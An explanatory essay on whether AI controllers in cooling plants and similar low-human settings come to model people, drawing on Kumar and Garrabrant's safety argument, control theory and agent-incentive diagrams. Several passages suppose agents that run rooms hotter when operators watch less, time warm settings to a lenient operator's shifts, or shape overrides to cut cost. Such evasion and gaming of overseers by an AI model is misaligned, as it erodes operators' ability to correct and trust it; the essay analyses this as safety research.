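# Learning in Places with Few People: Do Automated Laboratories, Plant Control and Chip Design Still Teach AI about Humans?

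## What does it mean for an AI to learn where few people are present?

Developers trained most widely used AI systems on text, images and video made by people, then adjusted them with human examples and ratings. Other systems, such as a program that adjusts the cooling in a data center or a robotic laboratory that tries one recipe after another and measures the results, learn mainly from machines and materials. Some AI safety researchers think that capable systems of this second kind could be safer to build. A system that models people well is better able to mislead them, so one that knows little about anything except pumps and crystals might be easier to trust.

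The proposal assumes that an agent in such a place learns little about people. Hardly anyone is in view in a cooling plant at three in the morning, but people built the plant, chose its settings for years before the agent arrived and decided what the agent should aim for. The agent could learn about people from any of this.

### A controller that sets a temperature

Many large buildings use chilled water to carry heat away. A chiller, which is a large refrigerating machine, cools the water, and pumps push it round the building, where it takes up heat before returning to the chiller. Somebody has to choose the temperature at which the water leaves the chiller, a target value that control engineers call a set point. The chiller uses less electricity when the water is warmer, but fans and pumps have to work harder, and above some temperature the rooms overheat. The best set point also changes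 with the weather and with the heat that the building's contents give off. Engineers call these outside influences, which the controller must offset, disturbances.

Suppose a program makes this choice every five minutes. It reads thermometers, power meters and a weather feed, and it puts out a number, say 7.5 °C. The program is an agent: it observes, it acts, and engineers train or tune it to score well on a stated measure. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The score comes from a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it did. For the step at time t, a simple reward would be

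r(t) = −E(t) − λ · max(0, T(t) − 27)

where E(t) is the electricity that the plant uses during the step, T(t) is the temperature of the warmest room in degrees Celsius, and λ is a weight that fixes how many units of electricity one degree of overheating is worth. Below 27 °C only electricity counts.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to increase its total reward. The total matters more than any single step, because a set point that saves power at noon can leave the building too warm at the start of a hot afternoon. Training usually maximises r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones.

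Trial and error on a real plant is slow, and some errors would damage the equipment. Engineers commonly avoid this in two ways. They can write a simulator, a program that imitates the plant, and let the agent make its mistakes there. Or they can use offline learning, which means training the agent on records of past operation instead of on its own trials. In an ordinary plant, a human operator chose most of the set points in those records or wrote the rules used to choose them. The records therefore show what followed the choices operators made, but contain little about the choices they avoided.

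### Three grades of knowledge about people

A human model is anything inside a system that lets it predict what people do, want, believe or approve of. This definition is broad, and the safety arguments are hard to assess without distinguishing at least three grades of human model.

Suppose the heat in the building rises at nine every weekday because people start work then and begin to load the computers. A policy that uses the clock and calendar to cool the rooms in advance relies on a trace of people, meaning a regularity in the data that people caused. The policy doesn't need to represent people, and it would work just as well if the tide had caused the same rise, so a trace barely counts as a model of humans.

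Suppose the plant now has an operator, a person who supervises it from the control room and can change its settings or take over. Whenever a room passes 26 °C, the operator overrides the agent, replacing its action with a colder set point. If the agent keeps the rooms at 25.9 °C because it predicts these overrides, it has a behavioural model, which predicts what a person will do without representing what the person believes or is trying to achieve.

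A model of minds would represent that the operator distrusts the thermometer in one room, suspects a failing pump and would like a quiet shift. If a technician replaces the thermometer and tells the operator, this model can predict that the overrides will become rarer, while a behavioural model fitted to last month's overrides will keep predicting the old pattern until new data correct it. The distinction is not sharp, because any system that accurately predicted one person's conduct across very many situations would probably have to represent something that functions like beliefs and aims.

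### Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for caution

The best-known argument for keeping human models out of AI is *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, and their arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to a controller that sets a single temperature.

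They first distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after looking at it for an hour. They use "human models" to mean models of these judging procedures. Their example is a program that predicts very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome.

They imagine developers who have built an AGI and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. The developers are fairly sure it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from a made-up city, and then on data from stranger ones to see how it handles unfamiliar inputs. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the developers feed in the real city's data and build what comes out?

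Kumar and Garrabrant think much depends on whether the system modelled humans. If it did not, a design that looks good to reviewers is decent evidence of a good design, because the system had no way to aim for what looks good to them. If it did, the design may look good because the system had a model of the reviewers. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of every 100 designs are good and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system has no model of reviewers, bad designs pass only when they happen to look right, say 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers then approve 36 good designs and 6 bad ones, so an approved design has an 86 per cent chance of being good. If the system does model what reviewers like, and 80 per cent of its bad designs pass as a result, equally careful reviewers approve 36 good designs and 48 bad ones, and the chance falls to 43 per cent.

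Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits. Human modelling raises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them. They compare this to a student studying past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that removing human models does not remove the problem entirely, since developers who reject a bad design, debug the system and run it again are also selecting for outputs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a model of approval can optimise against that model during every run.

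The worry about audits applies even if an AI has only a behavioural model of its reviewers. It can learn what passes review by predicting whether a reviewer will say yes or no, without modelling the reasons.

Kumar and Garrabrant next consider bugs. Programmers who make mistakes in implementing a correct theory of safe AI will end up with some program near the one they intended, so they would like all the nearby programs to be harmless too. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy case, an objective has its sign reversed. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while a system whose objective closely tracked human preferences would work against those preferences. Poor security creates a similar danger, because a system that accurately encodes human values and cares about them gives other actors something to threaten. Both dangers require a fairly good representation of what people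 want, which is part of a model of minds. A controller that has learned the Monday load curve has no such representation.

Most people who hear the proposal worry about manipulation. A system that knows which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook can more easily hide what it is doing, and Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." More elaborate manipulation takes more knowledge of people. To deceive someone in a new situation, a system must represent in some form what that person believes. A behavioural model is enough to find the actions that operators tend not to override. Even a trace can cause some trouble. If operators watch the plant closely only during the day, trial and error could produce a policy that runs the rooms hotter at night, using only the clock. The supervisors would then know less about their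 plant than they supposed, even though nobody had planned to deceive them.

Two further reasons apply only to very capable systems. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of computations that matter morally in their own right, for example because they feel pain. A sufficiently detailed model of a human might share whatever makes humans matter. This concern applies only to models of minds at the far end of the scale, not to a table of past overrides. The second reason is that unexpected agents may emerge. Predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through a space of programs, some of which are goal-directed reasoners themselves, and the search may settle on one whose goals nobody chose. Even when the task is only to predict behaviour, the best predictor may contain something that works like a mind. Kumar and Garrabrant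 themselves think that human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

They did not present the arguments as decisive. A system without human models is harder to put to good use, because someone must still turn a vague human wish into an exact task, and modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many jobs. They advised deciding early in a design whether to model humans, since it is worth doing either very well or not at all. They also wanted more engineering work on systems without human models, and they judged that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world would be significantly less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video, though they reported no experiment to support this. In 2020, Evan Hubinger pursued the same idea in his proposal for a "STEM AI", which would learn only science and engineering, and in 2021 Garrabrant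 debated the approach with the safety researcher Rohin Shah.

### The behaviorist genie

The idea of limiting what an AI may model is older than the 2019 post. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), describes a much stricter version. A "genie", in Bostrom's vocabulary, is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. The designers of a behaviorist genie keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and the hope was that this would be enough for some very important achievements.

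Two kinds of design might limit how an AI models humans. In one, the AI detects in its own reasoning when it is about to model a mind, and switches to an approved, simplified model. In the other, the AI runs a known algorithm, cannot improve itself and has abilities that its designers have shaped to make it poor at modelling humans from the start. Arbital lists a requirement for the first design that matters for cooling plants and laboratories: a reliable way to tell every time the AI tries to model a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". Humans partially affect almost everything in a plant, from the daily load to the alarm limits. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but they could not keep pace with a system that took up a new one every second.

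A commenter on the entry doubts that developers would accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also thinks that an AI that is under control only as long as it does not think about people must have something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in another way. This second objection is a good one against a filter fitted to an AI that would otherwise model people. It is weaker against an agent that never gains anything by modelling people, because such an agent needs no filter. Whether plant controllers and chip-layout programs are like that depends on their particular tasks and data.

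### Where experience comes from

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted less human knowledge in AI for the sake of safety, but other researchers want less of it to make AI more capable. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience. By experience they mean the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment, which they expect will eventually dwarf the human data behind today's systems. They argue that imitating humans cannot take a system far beyond humans, and that human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out.

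"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes agents that learn over long, continuous streams of activity instead of short conversations, act through sensors and machines as well as text, plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and receive "grounded" rewards. A grounded reward comes from a measured effect in the world, such as the tensile strength of a new material, whereas today's systems often learn from an expert's opinion of whether an action looks right. One of the paper's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematical proof. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. Human proofs became a tiny share of the total, but the program still worked throughout on mathematics as people had formalised it.

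The claim is a forecast that the paper supports with examples rather than a test. Investors have nonetheless backed it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that Silver left DeepMind and launched a London company that aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning, and that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

Silver and Sutton point out in a footnote that learning from experience can include learning from people. A dog learns entirely from experience, they write, but human interaction is part of that experience. They list energy consumption and distance as possible rewards, alongside profit, likes and exam results. They also count a person's report of whether a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because it measures an effect of the recipe. Some attention to people could also make an agent safer, they argue, because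 an agent that notices when its behaviour causes concern or distress could change course, and the reward itself could change in response to users' feedback. Noticing such reactions requires at least a behavioural model of the people around the agent, which is what worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

So how much a system knows about people depends on what its environment contains as well as on the amount of human data in its training. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), an earlier programme that Sutton helped to write, favours "ordinary experience" over special training sets and human assistance, and treats the environment only as something that sends and receives signals. An agent built on that plan receives signals caused by a stuck valve and by an operator's hand on the valve through the same channel, with no label to distinguish them.

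People also shape what an AI learns in simulation. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton's former student and business partner Khurram Javed discussed self-driving cars that learn this way. He said that engineers build the simulator, find that it differs from the road in some way that matters, correct it and train again, so a human stays in the loop. Sutton added that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Both men were arguing for agents that learn directly from the world, but their remarks also suggest that people are hard to exclude in either setting, since an agent in a simulator inherits its builders' choices and an agent in the real world may meet people, including its builders.

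### Four settings and three routes

Four kinds of work come closest to letting an agent learn from the physical world with few people present. In data-centre cooling and chemical-plant control, an agent adjusts temperatures, flows and valves to keep equipment within safe limits at low cost. In fusion research, an agent sets the voltages on magnetic coils that hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls of its vessel. In chip layout, an agent places blocks of circuitry on a piece of silicon so that the wires between them stay short and the chip runs fast. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice.

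Information about people could enter any of these settings by three routes. The designers put some of it there on purpose, and some would be a leak, meaning that it reaches the agent by a route they did not intend.

An agent in these settings learns about humans most directly through operators. They override its actions, change set points and shut machines down, and each intervention changes what the agent observes and often what reward it receives. An agent that experiences enough interventions can benefit from predicting the next one.

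Human-made data and objects carry information about people less directly. A ten-year cooling log records the habits of the staff who ran the plant, and a library of chip designs or chemical recipes records what engineers and chemists thought worth trying. People also chose where to put the plant's pipes and where to set its alarm limits. All of this certainly contains traces of people, but it is much less clear that a policy trained on it would ever combine them into a model of human behaviour, let alone of human minds.

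The remaining way for an AI to learn about people in such places is through its goals. Kahn defines reinforcement learning as a model learning to maximise a reward set by the person training it, and this holds in an empty plant as much as in a chat window. In the cooling example, the 27 °C limit and the weight λ on each degree above it reflect somebody's view of how much overheating matters compared with the electricity bill, but the agent receives only the resulting number. Kumar and Garrabrant suspected that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them, though this may be no more than a trace.

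## When does a controller have to model the people who affect it?

An agent can receive information about people without having any use for it. A few theorems in control theory and machine learning describe when an agent must contain a model of whatever acts on it in order to perform well. People act on most plants, but whether these theorems imply that a good controller has to model people depends largely on what each theorem counts as a model.

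### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, considered a regulator whose actions R combine with events S in the rest of the system to produce an outcome Z. In a cooling plant, S might be the heat load, R the cooling and Z the room temperature. They assumed that the events in S occur with fixed probabilities, and they counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter:

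H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

It is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

The proof starts from the assumption that a regulator that minimizes the entropy of the temperature sometimes responds to the same load with two different actions, which lead to different temperatures. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other would make the distribution of temperatures more lopsided and so lower its entropy, contradicting the assumption that it was already minimal. All the actions that the regulator takes at a given load must therefore lead to the same temperature, and it can drop all but one of them without loss, leaving a rule that assigns one action to each load. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events seen through a mapping. They accept that regulators that are not models may do equally well, but say that these are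 needlessly complex.

The standard objection is that this sense of "model" is very weak. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping can be constant, so a regulator that always takes the same action may count as a model of its surroundings. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a building that stays at 35 °C all year has zero entropy. A more recent version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), establishes that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates. The theorem leaves open whether a simpler interpretation would make more sense. A table that lists one set point for each heat load satisfies Conant and Ashby's definition but does not describe the people who produce the heat.

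### Cancelling a daily rhythm

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published it in 1976 for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. Wonham (2018) restated it in terms of sets and functions in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. Informally, the principle is that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to follow or cancel. Engineers call the source of those signals the exosystem. In a cooling plant, the exosystem is whatever makes the heat load rise and fall, including the people who use the computers.

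Wonham assumes that the whole system settles down from any starting state and that the controller then holds the error at exactly zero. He also assumes error feedback, which means that no outside input drives the controller while the error is zero, and that the exosystem's state can be recovered from the controller's. The disturbance continues while the error is zero, so the controller must keep producing a changing action to offset it. With no outside input, it can generate that action only from its own internal state, which must therefore evolve in step with the exosystem. A further result covers plants whose parameters vary. If regulation is to stay perfect under a rich enough range of variations, the controller must use error feedback and so must contain the internal model.

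Suppose that the computers in a building give off 10 MW of heat on average, and that their users' routine makes this swing by 2 MW above and below the average every day:

L(t) = 10 + 2 sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is the time in hours, φ sets the time of the peak, and ω = 2π/24 ≈ 0.262 radians an hour, or one cycle a day. The controller observes only the error e, which is how many degrees too warm the building is, and chooses the cooling power u. If each surplus megawatt-hour warms the building by 1 °C, the temperature changes by L − u degrees an hour, so it stays constant only if u always equals L.

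An ordinary industrial controller's output is a weighted sum of the current error and a running total of past errors. The running total can supply the constant 10 MW because it stays constant when the error is zero. For the same reason, it cannot supply the swing. With weights of 4 MW per degree on the current error and 1 MW per degree-hour on the running total, the building drifts about 0.37 °C above and below its target each day. Doubling both weights roughly halves the drift, to 0.18 °C, but no finite weights remove it.

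To remove it by feedback alone, the controller needs an oscillator. This is a pair of stored numbers, a and b, that change according to

da/dt = ωb + ke

db/dt = −ωa

where k is a positive weight, and the controller adds a to its cooling power. When the error is zero, a traces out a sine wave once every 24 hours without any input. When the error is not zero, the term ke adjusts the height and timing of the wave until it matches the load. The engineer has to supply the frequency, while feedback finds the rest. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, describes the generator of a sinusoid in the same way, with a fixed frequency and free amplitude and phase.

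The controller now represents the period, size and timing of the users' rhythm, and nothing else about them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that a system with this kind of internal model can also be interpreted as updating beliefs about the outside world. Here, those beliefs would be about the size and timing of the rhythm.

Real loads are less regular because people go home at weekends. The pattern therefore repeats weekly, at a basic frequency of 2π/168 ≈ 0.037 radians an hour, and the daily rhythm is at seven times that frequency. *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021) covers controllers that contain a bank of oscillators at multiples of one frequency, each of which removes the error at its own frequency. Such a bank could describe a working week in great detail. But because it represents only when the load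 rises, not why, on a public holiday it would still cool for a working day until the building became too cold.

The principle is less secure outside linear systems. In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020) note that extending it fully to nonlinear systems is still an open problem. They also construct a case in which no smooth controller with a finite internal state can keep the error at exactly zero under every small continuous change to the plant, and conclude that engineers who want robustness there should aim for approximate regulation. Neural-network policies regulate only approximately anyway, which weakens the principle considerably. If half a degree of error is acceptable, the controller without an oscillator succeeds even though it doesn't represent the users' rhythm.

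### Measuring the load directly

Now suppose the engineer installs a heat meter and the controller sets u = L + 4e. The cooling matches the load at every moment, and any initial error dies away. The controller no longer needs an oscillator, only the fact that 1 MW of cooling offsets 1 MW of heat.

Conant and Ashby illustrate this difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. When icy air blows past the animal, nerves in the skin detect the cause, and the body responds before the blood cools. They argue that control by error always leaves some variation, whereas control by cause can in principle be perfect. The oscillator avoids this limit only because a regular daily wave is completely predictable once the controller has locked on to it.

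The daily rhythm of activity becomes useful again if chilled water takes, say, an hour to reach the rooms, because the controller then has to set cooling for the load an hour ahead. The meter reads 10 MW twice a day, once while activity is rising and once while it is falling. An hour later, the load will be about 10.5 MW if activity was rising and 9.5 MW if it was falling. A single reading isn't enough to predict which, so the controller also needs a clock, an earlier reading or a stored copy of the daily cycle.

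With a meter, the controller thus has to store less about the users but receives more information about them. The temperature error shows only roughly what people did, while five-minute load readings show their holidays, deadlines and late nights. An engineer who adds the meter to simplify the controller may unintentionally give it this information, although nothing so far would lead the controller to use it.

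### Agents that can pursue many goals

A thermostat has one task, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must have learned if it can carry out many different instructions. They describe the environment by its transition probabilities P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the number of states is finite, that P never changes, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and observes the state in full.

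A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent may have to complete in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how anyone trained it. They prove that its policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

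|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Their proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and recording which option it chooses. Suppose the agent can win either by having a valve respond at most 60 times in 100 tries or by having it respond more than 60 times, and its first move reveals which option it has chosen. A competent agent will usually pick the more likely option. Varying the number 60 until the choice flips gives an estimate of how often the valve responds.

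The bound tightens as goals get deeper. An agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best agent would. For a transition with probability 0.9, its largest possible error is 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned its environment accurately if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals.

This theorem applies to people when their behaviour is part of the environment. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding an engineer is the better plan, unless one is unlikely to be around. A robot that chooses well across many variants of this task must have some estimate of where engineers are likely to be, which is a model of their behaviour.

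However, an agent may not have to model rare human behavior. Suppose an operator overrides one action in a hundred. At a depth of 101 and with δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability of an override, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that acts as if overrides never happened. To bring the bound down to 0.001, the agent would have to handle goals about 40,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues also conclude that imperfect agents with limited horizons need only sparse models of the more common transitions.

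In a small experiment, they also trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. The average error in the model they extracted fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extraction still worked well on average.

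Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has to reach its goal with its next action, even an optimal policy doesn't usefully limit the transition probabilities. This is roughly because choosing the best action only requires ranking the actions, and a ranking doesn't show how likely any of them is to work. A controller designed only for the next five minutes could therefore be optimal without containing an estimate of how often its operators step in.

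The assumptions fit machines better than people. An operator who comes to distrust the agent overrides it more often, so the transition probabilities change. Adding the operator's trust to the state could fix this, but the theorem requires the agent to observe the whole state, and it cannot observe trust. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the theorem to environments that the agent observes only in part. This matters a great deal here because what people believe and want is almost always hidden. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy contains information, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense.

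### Agents that must cope with change

An agent could also have a single goal that it must achieve under changed conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studied this case earlier. The agent is told what has changed and must do well without retraining. The paper measures performance by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of a large class of changes to the variables in its environment, its policies are enough to identify the full causal structure among all the variables that affect its payoff, including those it never observes. If the regret is small, the policies identify an approximate structure, whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

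This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the payoff but never its average. The proof again works by mixing changes in different proportions and finding the proportions at which the best decision switches.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, and must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms to make good decisions from the first day. A cooling agent faces a similar change if its users move to a four-day week. If its load meter works, the agent can follow the new readings. But the theorem also covers changes that remove some of the agent's inputs, and an agent that must cope with the four-day week when its meter is broken has to know how working hours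 produce heat.

The theorem has two limits that matter for plant control. First, it covers only decisions that affect the payoff directly, not by changing the environment. It therefore suits a load forecaster better than a cooling controller, which exists to change the temperature, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. Second, few real agents cope with every possible change. An agent that copes with fewer changes needs only part of the causal structure, and that part might not include people.

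### Drawing what an agent gains from people

These theorems concern what a capable agent must contain. A causal influence diagram helps with the more practical question of which facts about people would raise a particular agent's score. It is a loop-free graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs. Arrows show causes, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before making it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out tests that a designer can apply to such a graph before building the agent.

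For the cooling plant, let the agent choose a set point and let its payoff be the energy cost, which it tries to keep low. When the rooms get too warm, an operator overrides it with a colder setting, which uses extra power. The arrows are:

- from set point to plant temperature and to energy cost
- from user load to plant temperature and to energy cost
- from plant temperature to operator override
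- from operator override to energy cost

The test for observation is whether a variable would still carry information about the payoff, given the agent's decision and everything else the agent observes. To apply it, the designer adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and looks for an open path from the variable to a payoff that the decision can affect. The path can follow arrows in either direction. It is closed if it passes through something the agent already observes, except where two arrows on the path point to the same variable. There, the path is open only if the agent observes that variable or one of its effects.

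User load passes this test because an arrow leads directly from it to the energy cost, so an agent could gain from a load meter. The graph shows only that a gain is possible. If the load added the same amount to the energy cost at every set point, the meter reading would not help the agent choose one.

The users' working hours sit upstream of the load in the diagram, because they cause it. Once the agent reads the load, it gains nothing from knowing the hours, since they affect the cost only through the load. The same goes for the users' deadlines and moods. This is probably the best reason to think that a well-instrumented plant controller will model only the trace people leave in its readings, and not the people themselves. But if the weather also raises the load, and separately makes the chillers less efficient, an agent that reads the load but not the weather does gain from knowing how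 many people are at work, because this helps it infer how much of the load comes from the heat outside. With a weather feed, it no longer needs that information.

An override, by contrast, happens after the agent chooses the set point and partly because of it, so the agent cannot observe it in advance. The test therefore does not apply to the override itself, but it does apply to whatever makes an operator quick or slow to intervene. Suppose a warmer set point saves 40 kWh an hour, an override uses an extra 200 kWh, and two operators share the shifts equally. One overrides the warmer setting in 10 per cent of hours and the other in 40 per cent. If the agent doesn't know who is on duty, it should expect overrides in 25 per cent of hours. These would use an average of 50 kWh an hour, more than the warmer setting saves, so the agent should keep the cooler one. If it can read the roster, it can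 run warm only on the tolerant operator's shifts and save 20 kWh an hour there, or 10 kWh an hour averaged over all shifts. Past overrides are also valuable because the agent can use them to learn who is tolerant.

The test for influence is simpler. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the variable and from there to its payoff. User load fails this test because no path leads to it from the set point. That depends on the plant rather than the agent, and it may change. If computers slow down in warm rooms, the diagram gains an arrow from temperature to load, and the agent might save energy by slowing people's work.

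The override passes the test because the set point affects the temperature, the temperature affects whether the operator overrides, and an override affects the cost. In this plant, the agent's only reason to keep the rooms cool is to avoid the operator's override. A penalty for overheating, like the one in the 27 °C reward, would add a second reason, but the path through the operator would remain. The same test applies to reward tampering, where the path runs through the reward's settings. Finding out whether trained agents actually learn to avoid overrides requires experiments.

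Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommendation system with the same structure. The posts it chooses affect users' opinions, which affect their clicks, so rewarding the system for clicks gives it a reason to shape opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the cooling plant, the equivalent would be to penalize the agent for the energy it would have used without any override, which is close to using a path-specific objective. Designers usually still want the agent to respond to people. For example, it should stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but ideally have no reason to affect whether anyone presses it.

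The tests show where an incentive could exist but not how strong it is. They cover one decision at a time, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. They also depend on the designer having drawn the right arrows, which is hard when an operator watches the room through a camera only some of the time.

### What pushes an agent beyond a trace

The agent with the roster already has a use for a behavioural model, even though it has one narrow goal and plans only an hour ahead. Such a model becomes more valuable when an agent plans further ahead. Operators who keep finding the rooms warm in June may lower the temperature limit in July. An agent that plans five minutes ahead gains nothing from predicting this or from knowing how far the operators trust it, but an agent that counts July's energy bill towards its payoff can gain from both. It would gain more from representing trust,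 because trust determines how the operators will react to things the agent hasn't tried yet.

Broader goals involve people more directly. Holding a temperature requires facts about heat, but getting a failed pump replaced before the weekend requires knowing who can approve the order and whether they think the pump has failed. An agent that can take on both kinds of task needs at least a model of how the staff behave, and for some tasks it would do much better with a model of their minds.

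A controller probably has the most reason to model minds when people cause the changes it faces. Suppose a company announces that it will start charging each department for its electricity. Past records show how the load follows the calendar, but nothing like this. A controller that represents the departments as wanting to save money can predict that they will move heavy computing to cheaper hours, while one that has only learned their habits cannot. But the controller needs this prediction only if it has to act before the new pattern shows up in its readings. If it has a good meter and fast cooling, it can wait for those readings, and engineers can retrain it after a month.

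None of the four theorems shows that an agent must represent people's minds. A policy could encode the right response to each of a hundred announcements without representing anyone's beliefs or wishes, though such a policy gets harder to learn as the number of possible announcements grows.

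## What reaches a data-centre cooling or chemical-plant controller from people?

Google, Meta and a few other companies have let learning systems run real cooling plants, and a Japanese chemical company has used one to control a distillation column for more than four years. Their engineers have published plenty about energy but almost nothing about whether the controllers learned about people, so most of the answer has to be inferred from details of each system, such as the readings it received, whose decisions its training data recorded and how far ahead it planned.

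### What a cooling controller observes and controls

The chiller in the earlier example takes heat out of a building's water. In a large plant, the chiller usually passes that heat to a second loop of water, which flows to cooling towers outside. Some of the water evaporates there, and the rest returns cooler. Running the towers harder reduces the power the chiller needs, because it can reject heat into colder water. The cheapest balance between the two depends on the load, the weather and how many machines are running. On cold days, some plants can turn off the chillers' compressors and cool the water with the towers alone.

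*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for a cooling plant. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. It then chooses 12 settings, including the temperature set point of each chiller, the number of towers and pumps in use and the rate at which water flows to the towers. The reward is minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

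This reward does not include comfort. The team found it very hard to get anyone to say how heavily to penalise breaking a limit, which λ sets in the earlier example. So they wrote the requirements as limits instead, and the controller looks for the lowest energy use within them.

Data centres also have to control cooling on the server floor, where air handlers blow air across pipes of chilled water and into the aisles between the racks. A controller sets the fan speeds and valve openings. The main disturbance is heat from the servers, which the controller can measure almost directly from their power use.

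### Google's move from advice to control

Google and DeepMind began with a system that only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers used. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check its advice against the plant's limits. At a live site, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The published graph covers one typical day, on which efficiency improved when staff switched the recommendations on and worsened when they switched them off. This is good evidence that the system saved energy, but not of how much it would save over a year.

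*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that data-centre managers decided whether to follow each of the AI's recommendations. If they tended to reject unusual advice on hot afternoons, the resulting records would contain few examples of unusual settings in hot weather. A network trained on those records could learn to avoid such settings without representing the caution that made them rare.

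The operators liked the savings but told the developers that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. By late 2017, Google had given the system direct control, which it announced in August 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes the system takes a snapshot of the plant, predicts the effects of many combinations of actions and sends the best permitted one to the site. The system has eight safety mechanisms. For example, it discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence and checks the rest against limits that the operators defined. The plant's local control system then checks them against its own limits. Operators can exit AI control at any time, and the conventional rules take over.

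The developers kept the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, the improvement over the plants' past efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data, which is plausible, but a comparison with past performance can't separate the effect of the data from that of changes in weather or equipment.

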